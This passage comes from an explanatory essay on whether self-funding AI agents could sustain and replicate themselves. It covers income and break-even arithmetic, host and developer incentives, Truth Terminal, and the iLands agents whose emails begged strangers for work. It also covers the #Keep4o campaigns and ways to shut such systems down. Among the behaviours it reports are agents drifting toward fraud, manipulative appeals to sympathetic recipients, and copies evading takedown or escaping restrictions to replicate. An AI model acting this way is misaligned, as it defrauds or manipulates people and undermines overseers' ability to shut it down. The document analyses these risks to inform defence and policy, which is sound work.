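Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down wages, especially for remote programmers in junior and mid-level jobs. This would also reduce the agents' own earnings, since they would be competing for the same work. But prices don't fall for all kinds of work at once. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. An agent that found a new kind of job early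 might earn well until others began offering the same work.

If the price settled exactly at the agent's own cost, the agent would meet the break-even condition but could still run out of money through bad luck. Suppose an agent has $240 in savings, costs $24 a day to run, and earns either $48 or nothing each day with equal probability. It breaks even on average, but it has about a 60% chance of running out of money within a year, and if it carries on indefinitely it is certain to run out.

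A small average profit makes the agent much more likely to survive. If the chance of a good day rises from 50% to 55%, the agent makes an average of $2.40 a day, and its chance of ever running out of money falls to about 13%. An agent can therefore last a long time without getting rich, but it needs some advantage that its rivals can't easily copy.

### Niches, pauses and fraud

Qu and colleagues accept that covering costs is too hard for most agents now, but argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time. It might find a task that nobody else has bothered to automate. If ten small importers each paid $3 a day for an agent to watch an obscure set of customs rules, and the agent spent $24 a day, it would make a daily profit of $6. A market that small would hardly interest a large company, and the importers would have little reason to switch if the service worked.

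A niche like this could keep one agent running for years, but it couldn't support a growing population. A second copy serving the same importers would split the $30 with the first, and neither would cover its costs, so each new copy would need its own niche. An agent that depends on one small niche may therefore earn enough to keep running but still be easy to shut down, because it can't pay for the extra copies that would make shutting it down harder.

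Intermittent work is a stronger reply because it reduces the $24 cost. An agent doesn't need a GPU while it has nothing to do. Suppose a simple script watches for orders on a small server that costs $6 a month. When an order arrives, the script rents a GPU for an hour at $1, loads the model, does the job and closes the rental. If the customer pays $3, the agent clears $2, and three jobs a month cover the server. sami's $5 would almost have paid for a month of the server.

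This makes survival on a tiny income much more plausible than the hourly figures suggest. But the script can only wait for orders, and somebody has to attract them. OpenLife used most of three months' compute before it made one sale. A dormant agent would use almost none of that compute, but it would also lose most of its chances of being noticed by a customer.

Fraud faces much less price competition, because honest companies stay out of it and the victim of a fake invoice doesn't compare prices. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to raise its income may drift towards crime because crime pays better, which would also make the agent more dangerous.

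AI can already do some of the work involved in theft. Anthropic built a benchmark from 405 smart contracts with real security flaws. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and the benchmark scores agents by the value of the funds they steal in simulation. Those simulated funds aren't income, and real thieves would compete for targets. Once one agent has emptied a contract, another agent that finds the same flaw gets nothing, even if both run the same model.

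Crime would also get an agent shut down sooner, though perhaps not soon enough to deter it. An honest agent that clears $2 a day needs 350 days to make $700, while a fraudulent one that clears $100 a day needs only a week. If investigators then close the fraudulent agent's account but miss its wallet, the $700 can pay for 29 days of computing at $24 a day while it looks for another victim.

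## Why people might keep a profitable AI running

Anyone who controls a computer can switch off an agent running on it, however much money the agent has. But if the agent shares its income with that person, they lose money by switching it off. The developer, the company renting out the server and the agent's customers may also want it to keep running.

In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described Bitcoin as the first example of a new form of life, which lives "because it can pay people to keep it alive". The article appeared in a cryonics magazine and was mainly about how to replace Congress with prediction markets. Merkle added that people pay for the service Bitcoin performs, that anyone can run a copy of its code, and that the network quickly discards corrupted copies. He thought the only realistic way to kill it was to make its service so obsolete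 that nobody would pay for it, which would leave it with no money to pay anyone.

### How far the comparison with Bitcoin goes

Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight agent, and software can automatically pay hosts from the agent's wallet. The agent would run out of money for hosting if its customers left.

However, Bitcoin creates the coins it pays with, so miners earn them even when hardly anyone is using the currency. The coins are worth something as long as people want to hold them. An AI has to earn money from customers before it can pay a host. It could issue its own token, but the tokens of the agent projects described earlier fell an average of 93% from their peaks.

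A Bitcoin miner also can't change the rules to pay himself more, because other people's copies of the software would reject his blocks. But if an AI agent makes a $10 daily profit and pays half to its host, the host could take all of it by replacing the wallet address in the agent's files with his own. Buterin's scheme for splitting a wallet's key among many machines would protect the agent's savings, but the host could still direct new payments to himself.

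Bitcoin's users also depend on each other, unlike an AI's customers. A bitcoin is useful because other people accept it, so a miner who moves to a technically better currency may earn coins that nobody wants. An AI's customers can switch to a better model one at a time, and each gets the full benefit immediately. Merkle considered obsolescence the one realistic threat to Bitcoin, and most AI models become obsolete within a year or two.

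### Hosts and the people who bear the harm

Suppose each host earns $5 a day from a copy that causes $20 a day of expected harm, spread evenly over a million people. The host's own share of that harm is 0.002 cents a day, so he gains by keeping the copy running, even though the million people together lose $15 a day from each copy.

| Copies running | Hosts' income per day | Harm per day | Each person's share of the harm |
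|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $20 | 0.002 cents |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $5 million | $20 million | $20 |

With 1,000 copies, each person loses about $7.30 a year, which is too little for most people to write a complaint about. In the last row, everyone is a host and is $15 a day worse off than if no one were. Even then, a host who switches off his copy gives up $5 a day and saves only 0.002 cents a day.

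In theory, the million people could pay a host $6 a day to stop and still be $14 better off. But collecting a fraction of a cent from each of them would cost far more than $6, and the offer would encourage others to start copies so they could be paid to stop. A host who had to bear a quarter of the harm would gain nothing by continuing. This is the reasoning behind legal duties on hosts.

The hosts in this example could keep their copies running without being callous, because each host would be unlikely to see any harm. An expected harm of $20 a day could mean a one-in-50,000 chance each day that the copy takes part in a $1 million fraud. A host would wait 137 years on average for that to happen, so most hosts could honestly say that their copy had never hurt anyone. Among 1,000 copies, there would be a fraud about every 50 days.

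Some of the trouble would reach the host directly, because complaints about spam or fraud committed by a copy in his home would lead to his internet connection. A host who expects this to cost him $1,000 once every 100 days is losing $10 a day on average to earn $5, so he should stop out of self-interest. The collective problem is therefore worst when the harm is hard to trace. To keep the agent running, the host must also prefer it to other uses of the machine, such as mining cryptocurrency without the AI.

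### What the developer gets

Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing income between an agent's copies and the developer who built the first one. With separate wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns. With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and spend from a single fund that the developer set up. The third is the tax on each copy's surplus described earlier.

Suppose 100 copies each clear $2 a day after costs, and the tax is 25% once a copy has built up its reserve.

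| Arrangement | Developer's income per day | Developer's financial hold over the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate wallets | Nothing | None |
| Shared wallet | Up to $200 | Can empty the fund that pays for every copy |
| Tax | $50 | Can take the surplus, but not the copies' reserves |

Separate wallets give the developer no financial reason to keep the copies running, or to repair them when a website changes its login page. The shared wallet gives the strongest reason, but it lets the developer stop all the copies by withdrawing the money. Under the tax, the developer has a reason to maintain the copies and can't easily cut off their funds, so this arrangement is the most likely to produce a system that lasts. The shared wallet and the tax both involve payments to the developer that investigators could trace.

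A developer might still hesitate to build something that could slip out of his control. Qu and colleagues reply that agents in use today are mostly at risk from the platforms they depend on, which suspend accounts, limit access and change their policies, so an agent that can move elsewhere is a safer source of income. This is a good argument for spreading an agent across several companies, but a developer can do that and still keep a way of shutting it down, which he would have little commercial reason to give up.

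Some developers won't be motivated by money. Qu and colleagues point out that Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU all began as experiments, and they expect some people to release agents with independent wallets as experiments too. But a curious developer may lose interest after launching the agent, and the copies would then have to keep running without repairs.

### Truth Terminal and its owner

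The best-known AI with a fortune attached to it is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he built it on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model, and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. Helm reported for The Information that it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it in the summer of 2024.

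According to IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked Andreessen for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, and a reserve of $20,000 to $30,000 in case something impaired its ability to make money. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. At $24 a day, the reserve alone would pay for at least 833 days of computing.

In October someone created a memecoin called GOAT in response to Truth Terminal's posts. The bot endorsed it, the price soared, and some people began calling the bot the first AI millionaire. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* explains that the bot did not invent the coin, contrary to a popular version of the story, and adds that Ayrey has admitted the bot is only semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion. Ayrey has also said that he manages its wallet and intends to transfer it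 to a legal entity, according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*.

This makes Truth Terminal poor evidence that an AI can support itself, but a good example of why somebody would support one. Ayrey could switch it off, but the money in its wallet gives him a strong reason not to. People who bought GOAT also had a reason to want the bot to keep posting and attracting attention, although they had no control over it and could sell their coins at any time. Andreessen seems mostly to have been amused by it, and an AI that people find entertaining may not need to do useful work to get their support.

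### Agents that asked strangers for $20

In the late summer of 2026, AI agents began emailing journalists, academics and lawyers to ask for paid work. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that have their own names, memories and budgets. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of their offers, such as fact-checking an article for $20 and explaining what an AI agent is. An agent can spend its earnings on the computing it needs. Its owner could in theory make a profit, but many of the emails were about how little the agents were earning.

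Some of the emails were closer to begging. One agent, Yun, wrote to Futurism that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that its listing had "zero orders in 26 days". Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that Yun called its search for work a "survival mechanic" and that its profile picture appeared to show a child.

Running out of money was less final than these appeals implied. Smith (2026) shared a post by Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, explaining that an agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable state called "Deep Rest". Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in it. Tang said the average agent spent 230 of the platform's tokens a day and that 1,000 tokens were worth about $1 of computing, so an agent cost roughly 23 cents a day. New agents received enough tokens to last two to six weeks.

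An agent that costs 23 cents a day to run can keep going for 87 days on one $20 payment. If it sends ten emails a day, it needs only one recipient in 870 to pay $20. If each email wastes ten seconds of somebody's time, the 870 emails waste almost two and a half hours. This is a smaller version of the hosts' problem, because one agent gains $20 while hundreds of strangers each lose too little to fight over.

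The agents also picked recipients who might sympathize. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some form. Tang apologized and wrote that a review had found no instructions from the platform and no people directing the emails. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an agent with a shrinking budget and an email account could plausibly have come up with the tactic without being told to.

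A few people did pay for the agents' work. iLands advertises one agent that earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel, another that won a $105 contract to improve a business's local visibility, and a third that got a paid commission from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. These were featured examples from a network that had 77,508 active agents by 23 October. If average spending per agent hadn't changed, the network was using about $17,800 of computing a day. Tang had said in September that the company was covering much of the cost, so the agents have so far depended more on the company than on their customers to keep running.

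Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), by a freelance writer who had received more than a dozen of the offers, objects that the agents weren't trying to make money for their creators but were competing for his work to pay their own bills. The owners may still get something other than money from them. iLands describes a mutual-aid network called Sanctuary, which looks after "abandoned" agents under shared custody and keeps a public ledger of every token. If it works as described, an agent can keep running after its owner loses interest, as long as iLands stays in operation.

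### Cloud companies and workers

A cloud company has less reason than a host to protect any one agent. An agent that rents the cheapest A100 pays $26.16 a day, but the company loses that income only if the card sits idle after the agent is evicted. If other customers are waiting for GPUs, the company can rent the card to one of them within the hour.

Agents are more likely to benefit from a cloud company's inattention. Suppose the company makes $6 a day from an agent, and finding out who is behind the account takes an hour of an employee's time at $50. That would cost more than eight days' profit, so the company won't investigate unless someone complains. Small providers that accept cryptocurrency might have more at stake. If 1,000 agents each rented an A100 from these providers, the rentals would bring in about $9.5 million a year, and a provider that depended on that income would have good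 reason to resist rules against anonymous customers.

Qu and colleagues also mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Someone who gets most of his income from an agent would want it to keep running, even if he knew little about what it did for its customers. If he changed his mind, he couldn't shut it down as a host could, because it doesn't run on his machine.

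### Customers who depend on the service

Customers often stay with a service because switching is too much trouble. Suppose a newer model would do the customs work from the earlier example for $2 a day instead of $3. If moving the records and checking the new system's work cost $200, the importer would need 200 days to recover that money. An importer who expects an even better model in six months would reasonably keep the current one until then.

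OpenAI's customers have repeatedly had to go through such changes. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that the models due to be shut off included versions that customers had fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples. A company that had spent months on one of these versions would have to train a replacement. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) advises website owners to check whether their plugins use models that OpenAI will remove in January 2027. Some owners may not know which model their website depends on.

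OpenAI went ahead with its plans anyway, because it holds the weights and decides which models to serve. But if the developer of an open-weight agent stopped supporting it, customers could pay someone else to run the same weights, and might prefer that to spending $200 on a new system.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Some people want to keep a particular model even when a better one is free. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. After requests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

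*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign. In 402 of them (27%), users expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as treating it as a companion. Others relied on it for work, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Some liked its manner, including a user who found GPT-5 unpleasant and wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger set of posts and classifies 6,262 of them, about 11%, as about collective action such as circulating petitions.

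The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that the earlier feedback had shaped the personality of newer models, and that the people who wanted GPT-4o back had needed more time to move their work. Users objected again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time the company went ahead with the retirement.

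No one has shown that GPT-4o did anything to save itself, and it didn't have to, because users missed its warmth, though critics had called one version almost sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards this kind of attachment as a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators may have to act before attachment becomes widespread, and notes that users of Replika, a companion app, reacted similarly to changes in 2023.

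Even 0.1% of a very large user base could keep a model running if they had its weights. If 10,000 people each paid $5 a month, they could rent 27 H100s at the earlier price of $60 a day each, even if the model earned nothing from anyone else.

Some campaigners have asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. On 7 October 2026, eight months after the model was retired, a supporter called BlueBeba proposed releasing them as an archive. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), he wanted only the finished model, without the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI wouldn't have to keep serving the model, but once people had downloaded the weights, it couldn't retire the model again.

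Users also defend features that have little to do with companionship. The November 2026 petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* asks OpenAI to cancel its plan to retire an older voice mode on 11 December, partly because some people rely on it for work or accessibility.

### Whether people would simply replace it

These incentives might lead a host to protect his income but not the particular AI that earns it. If one agent makes him $5 a day and a newer one would make him $6, he has a reason to delete the first. If installing the replacement takes an hour of his time, valued at $20, the extra income covers that in 20 days. He can also switch the new one off whenever he wants.

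This objection is mostly right about hosts and cloud companies. They are interested in an agent only while it pays better than the alternatives, so a system that relied on them would have to keep up with every new model. Customers are slower to leave, but switching costs usually delay them by months rather than decades. Users who are attached to a model are the exception, because they don't see a better model as a substitute. GPT-4o's defenders were too few to change OpenAI's mind in 2026, but there would have been enough of them to run the model themselves.

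Replacing the AI also does little for the public if the new agent behaves like the old one. The host who now makes $6 a day instead of $5 may still be causing $20 of harm. The original AI has failed to survive, but the host has a stronger incentive to keep the business going.

Being able to switch off one copy also doesn't mean being able to switch off all of them. iLands features a rock band of seven agents, each with a different owner. Any one owner could presumably withdraw their agent, but the other six could carry on. Similarly, a host can shut down only the copies it runs, and a customer can cancel only their own subscription.

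Scattered ownership can even reward hosts who refuse to shut down their copies. Suppose 1,000 hosts split $5,000 a day equally, and half of them stop. If the customers stay and the remaining copies can handle the extra work, the other 500 hosts each earn $10 a day instead of $5. Bitcoin miners benefit in the same way when their competitors quit. The hosts most worried about harming the public stop first, leaving those who are least worried and now have twice as much to lose by stopping.

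## How such a system could be shut down

Hosts who refuse to switch off their copies can't protect the system if all the copies depend on the same few companies. A cloud provider or digital currency issuer can stop many copies at once if it knows which accounts belong to the system and has a reason to act.

### What the system still depends on

| What it needs | Who controls it | What they can do | Main limit |
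|---|---|---|---|
| A rented machine | The cloud company | Close the account and delete its files | Reaches only that company's machines |
| A model it uses over the internet | The company serving the model | Refuse its requests | Doesn't affect agents that run an open-weight model themselves |
| Conversion into ordinary money | Exchanges and payment services | Refuse or report the transfer | Doesn't affect payments between two wallets |
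| Stablecoins | The issuer | Freeze the coins | Doesn't affect other currencies |
| Electricity and network access | Utilities, network operators, the building's owner | Disconnect the machine | Also cuts off everyone else on the same connection |

The company that serves a rented model has the most control. If 1,000 agents run on 50 cloud services but all send their prompts to Claude through Anthropic, Anthropic can stop all of them by closing their accounts. If the agents run an open-weight model on rented GPUs, all 50 cloud companies would have to shut down the agents they host.

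Freezing an agent's money could work almost as quickly. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that agents mostly pay in stablecoins because they need predictable prices. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze coins and do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent with all of its $240 in a frozen wallet and a $24 bill due tomorrow could run for only one more day.

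A stablecoin issuer has to know which wallet to freeze, and the agent may keep its savings in another currency. Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, which asked 36 language models to make open-ended decisions about money. They chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases but bitcoin as a long-term store of value in 79%. Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, so if agents behaved as the models did, freezing their stablecoins would often leave their savings untouched.

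US financial rules for cryptocurrency mostly apply at exchanges, where people convert it into ordinary money. An agent that pays all its bills in cryptocurrency might never use an exchange. But the people it pays usually do, because they owe rent and electricity bills in dollars. The exchange can then ask them where the coins came from.

Cutting the power to a data centre is certain to stop an agent running there, but if the agent is renting only one of the building's 10,000 GPUs, the outage also stops the jobs on the other 9,999. Closing the agent's account stops the agent without affecting anyone else.

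### Creating copies faster than others remove them

All of these measures remove copies, but the system can respond by starting new ones. Qu and colleagues say that a line of copies persists when it creates working copies faster than others take them down. If the system pays its own costs, how fast it can create copies depends on how much money it can save.

Suppose a copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 to run. If setting up a new copy costs $60, the $6 daily surplus pays for one every ten days, or 0.1 new copies a day. The population's daily growth rate is then

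*g* = (*R* − *C*) / *K* − *d*

where *R* is a copy's daily income, *C* its daily running cost, *K* the price of setting up a new copy, and *d* the takedown rate. If defenders remove 5% of the copies each day, the population grows by 5% a day and doubles in about 14 days. If they remove 15% a day, it halves in about 14 days.

The population stays level if defenders take down 10% of the copies each day. An average copy then lasts ten days and saves $60, the price of its replacement. Anything that reduces the surplus or makes new copies more expensive lowers the takedown rate that defenders need.

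| Situation | New copies per copy per day | Takedown rate that holds the population level |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.1 | 10% a day |
| Income falls from $30 to $27 | 0.05 | 5% a day |
| A new copy costs $120 | 0.05 | 5% a day |
| Both changes | 0.025 | 2.5% a day |
| Income falls to $24 | 0 | Any takedowns shrink it |

A 10% drop in income halves the rate at which the system can copy itself, because the whole drop comes out of a thin surplus. This is a good argument for a proposal by Qu and colleagues to add economic friction to fully automated business. If defenders could remove only 5% of copies a day, an extra cost of $3 a day per copy would be enough to stop their growth. Honest companies that use agents would also have to pay it, unless they could show who they were.

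Fast copying is a serious problem when the machines are stolen, but it hardly helps a copy that has to pay for its successor. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took an hour or less, whereas by this calculation a copy needs ten days to save the money.

### Where the simple model fails

The formula treats each removal as independent, but one decision can remove many copies. Suppose all the copies use one cloud company, which has a 5% chance each day of discovering and closing all their accounts. The average takedown rate is still 5%, so the formula still predicts that the population will double every 14 days. But the chance that any copies are left after 100 days is only about 0.6%.

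Problems at one cloud provider can spread to many services. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other cryptocurrency platforms within minutes, as Wu recounts. The platforms went down because their own software ran on Amazon's machines, while Bitcoin and Ethereum, which have no central point of failure, kept running.

The formula also assumes that each new copy can earn as much as the first. Growing from one copy to 1,000 would take about 20 weeks at the 5% rate, and by then the copies would need $30,000 a day from customers. They would have to advertise to attract that much business, and investigators could read the advertisements, place a $3 order and see which wallet received the money. The 2025 paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* recommends a similar approach on a larger scale, extending existing systems for spotting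 cryptocurrency fraud so that they also detect harmful behaviour by agents.

Finding an agent that doesn't advertise is harder, because it looks like an ordinary customer. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and newly started inference servers as warning signs, but AI companies produce all of these every day. Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to ownerless agents. A test that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 honest customers. If checking each flagged account cost $50 in staff time, the company would spend roughly $5,600 per agent found.

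Defenders also have limited staff, so the share of copies they take down each day may fall as the population grows. A team that can remove 50 copies a day can shrink a population of 400, which creates 40 new ones a day, but not a population of 1,000, which creates 100.

Small populations can also die out through bad luck. Even with a creation rate of 10% a day and a takedown rate of 5%, a single copy's line has a 50% chance of dying out, because defenders may find the copy before it has saved enough for a successor. With ten copies, the chance that every line dies out is about 0.1%. Early action is therefore much more effective than the same effort later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, humans would most likely lose control gradually, which would give defenders time to act if they were watching for the signs.

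### Whether an agent can be unstoppable

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the survey by IC3 researchers first published in June 2026, warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. This warning seems to conflict with the survey's point, mentioned earlier, that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous.

The survey distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, without following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Language models have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, and smart contracts have execution autonomy. An agent on a rented server has only intelligence autonomy, even if it has a wallet.

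According to the IC3 survey, somebody might build an unstoppable agent on purpose, or an agent doing ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The survey identifies decentralised infrastructure, meaning networks of machines with no common owner, as the main concern, because no single party there has the authority to intervene. It leaves open how to detect and stop such an agent.

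So the two claims are compatible, but the second describes something that doesn't seem to exist yet. Even on a decentralised network, each machine has an owner who can unplug it, though the owner may not want to if the agent pays well. These networks are also smaller than they look. Wu reports that one, io.net, lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Another, Chutes, pays its computing providers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers. An agent that relied on this cheap computing could lose it when the subsidy ended, even if nobody was trying to shut the agent down.

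The survey is too reassuring when it cites the 2025 RepliBench tests to describe copying onto outside machines as still out of reach. Air and colleagues had already demonstrated such copying in May 2026. The RepliBench tests also found that models struggled with identity checks. The newer experiment doesn't contradict that finding, because its agents broke into the machines they used and never had to open an account.

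Developers can build limits into agents that handle money. The survey suggests spending caps and circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it starts spending unusually fast. In the earlier example, a cap of $25 a day would let the agent pay its $24 bill but not the $60 for a new copy. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* suggests kill switches for smart contracts. These limits would help with an ordinary commercial agent that went wrong, but a developer who wanted an agent to be unstoppable would leave them out.

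### What botnet takedowns suggest

Police and technology companies have long experience of shutting down software that has no legitimate owner and runs on thousands of machines. One example is the botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Qu and colleagues cite botnets as something that began on the fringe and had lasting effects.

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of several hundred servers around the world that ran Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malicious software. Police then used Emotet's update system to send the infected computers a file that would delete the program in April, which took far less work than cleaning each computer separately. But Emotet was back by November, because enough people still had the skills and motive to rebuild it.

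GameOver Zeus, a network of roughly 500,000 to a million infected computers, was hard to stop because the computers passed instructions to one another. In 2014, the FBI and its partners obtained court orders and redirected the computers' traffic to servers they controlled. A new version appeared within weeks, though it was much smaller at first.

These cases suggest that defenders can disable a very large network without finding every machine, but that the network may return if its operators remain free. A self-funding AI might have no command server to seize if each copy ran its own model and made its own decisions. It would also be easy to rebuild if the model were open-weight. But unlike most hijacked computers, the copies would have to pay bills and find customers, and each payment would give investigators another lead.

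### Emergency plans for a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if ordinary takedowns failed. It finds none of them reliable.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless metal-clad building would reduce the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while much of the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

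Shutting down the internet would slow a rogue AI's spread, but a complete shutdown is unlikely to work because the network has so many alternative routes. Hospitals, banks and the people fighting the AI also need the internet. The third measure is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or use up its computing resources. Vermeer regards these programs as speculative and warns that humans could lose control of them as well.

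This bleak assessment concerns a much more dangerous AI than a program that sells customs advice to pay for its server. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread around the world, threatens humanity and can keep running without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. A system that rents its machines depends on human maintainers, and the machines' owner can end the rental without destroying anything.

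In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) matches the response to the severity of the incident. At the lowest level, defenders monitor the system more closely and isolate the affected machines. At the next level, governments coordinate with other countries to shut down parts of the network and deny the AI compute. They shut down power and industrial production only at the highest level, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A profitable agent on a few hundred rented machines would belong at the lowest level.

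Gruetzemacher also separates containing a system from eliminating the threat, and argues that defenders who lift containment too early will have to start over. With an open-weight model, elimination would have to mean removing the running copies and the accounts, money, instructions and saved notes that made them part of this system, rather than deleting every stored file. Somebody could still download the same weights later, but that alone would not restore the business.

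Governments would also need to know who, if anyone, controlled the system. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution, or working out who was behind the attack, emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. An agent without an owner could be hard to distinguish from one that a foreign government secretly owned.

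### Who is responsible for an unowned system

Courts can't jail a program, and Qu and colleagues note that the law doesn't currently treat AI software as a legal actor. Courts look instead to the people who developed, deployed or operated it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't establish that they were liable.

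Someone can still be responsible for an "unowned" program. If a developer collects $50 a day from 100 copies and repairs them when they break, the developer is the obvious person to pursue in court. Responsibility is harder to assign if the developer released the program anonymously years ago, takes no money from it, and the program has since rewritten much of its own code. Wu considers accountability in such cases unresolved, although existing rules can assign it when a known company deploys an agent.

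The Tornado Cash prosecutions show that legal liability can depend on who operates a service. Tornado Cash was a mixer, which pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. US guidance from 2019 treats anonymising mixers as money transmitters, a regulated business, and prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands brought cases against Tornado Cash's developers. According to the IC3 survey, the American argument is based more on running the service than on having written its code. If an agent runs the service itself, it isn't clear who would be liable under this argument.

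One proposal is to give such agents a limited legal identity, similar to a company's, so that courts could fine them or order them to stop. Qu and colleagues see practical advantages but warn that people could use it to escape liability. Suppose an agent with $700 in its wallet causes a $100,000 loss. If the agent alone were liable, the victim would recover at most 0.7%. A compulsory $10,000 bond would raise that to only about 11%.

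They prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's money while keeping the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable for the rest. Those people could include hosts, who would then have a reason to ask what a program does before accepting its payments. This approach would be less effective against an anonymous developer who wants no money, although courts could still act against the hosts and cloud companies.

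### How company safety frameworks treat replication

The law mostly acts after something has gone wrong, but AI companies also publish safety frameworks that set out which tests a model must undergo and which abilities require stronger safeguards before release. Air and colleagues report that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now uses self-replication as a release threshold, which is consistent with the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

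The companies may still consider replication dangerous, and a model that can replicate may also cross a threshold for another ability, such as hacking. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute tests for replication as an early sign that a system could escape human control. But dropping the replication threshold looks badly timed, given how quickly models were improving in Palisade's tests.

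The change matters less for models that the companies run on their own computers, because the companies can cut off an agent after release. A threshold would be more useful for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them. The models that copied their own weights in Palisade's tests were open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba, so a stricter rule at Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't have applied to them.

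Companies also need to decide what to do if a copy is running somewhere it shouldn't be. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that industry frameworks had no clear threshold for when losing control of a system should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers agree on a threshold in advance and practise using it, and that governments consider making companies report such incidents. A cloud company that found one suspicious agent would then know whom to call, and could ask other providers to check for other copies before the agent had saved enough money to start more.

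## Whether wanting to survive implies being able to harm humanity

How hard people should work to remove a self-funding AI depends on what it would do if they left it alone. It takes several more steps of argument to conclude that an AI would wipe out humanity because it wants to survive, or that it is harmless because it quietly pays its server bills.

### Four claims that come apart

An AI that wants to survive won't necessarily be able to. Even if it can survive, it may be unable to do catastrophic harm, or may have no reason to.

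An AI can have survival as a goal and be very bad at it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in a simulated town. They told the agents in the prompt that their ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive" and warned them in capital letters that they would die if their energy ran out. In one version of the town, all ten agents ran on GPT-5-mini, and all ten died within a week because they didn't take the steps that would have kept them alive, according to Emergence AI's blog post about the study, also titled *Emergence World*.

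The computer worm Conficker survived for years without wanting anything. It began spreading between Windows computers in late 2008, infected millions of them, and was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later. Companies and public bodies spent a lot of money cleaning it up, but it never came close to threatening humanity, and surviving for so long didn't make it any more capable of doing so.

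A program can also do serious harm without surviving for long. WannaCry, another worm, infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A security researcher stopped most of the outbreak within hours by registering a web address that the worm was programmed to check.

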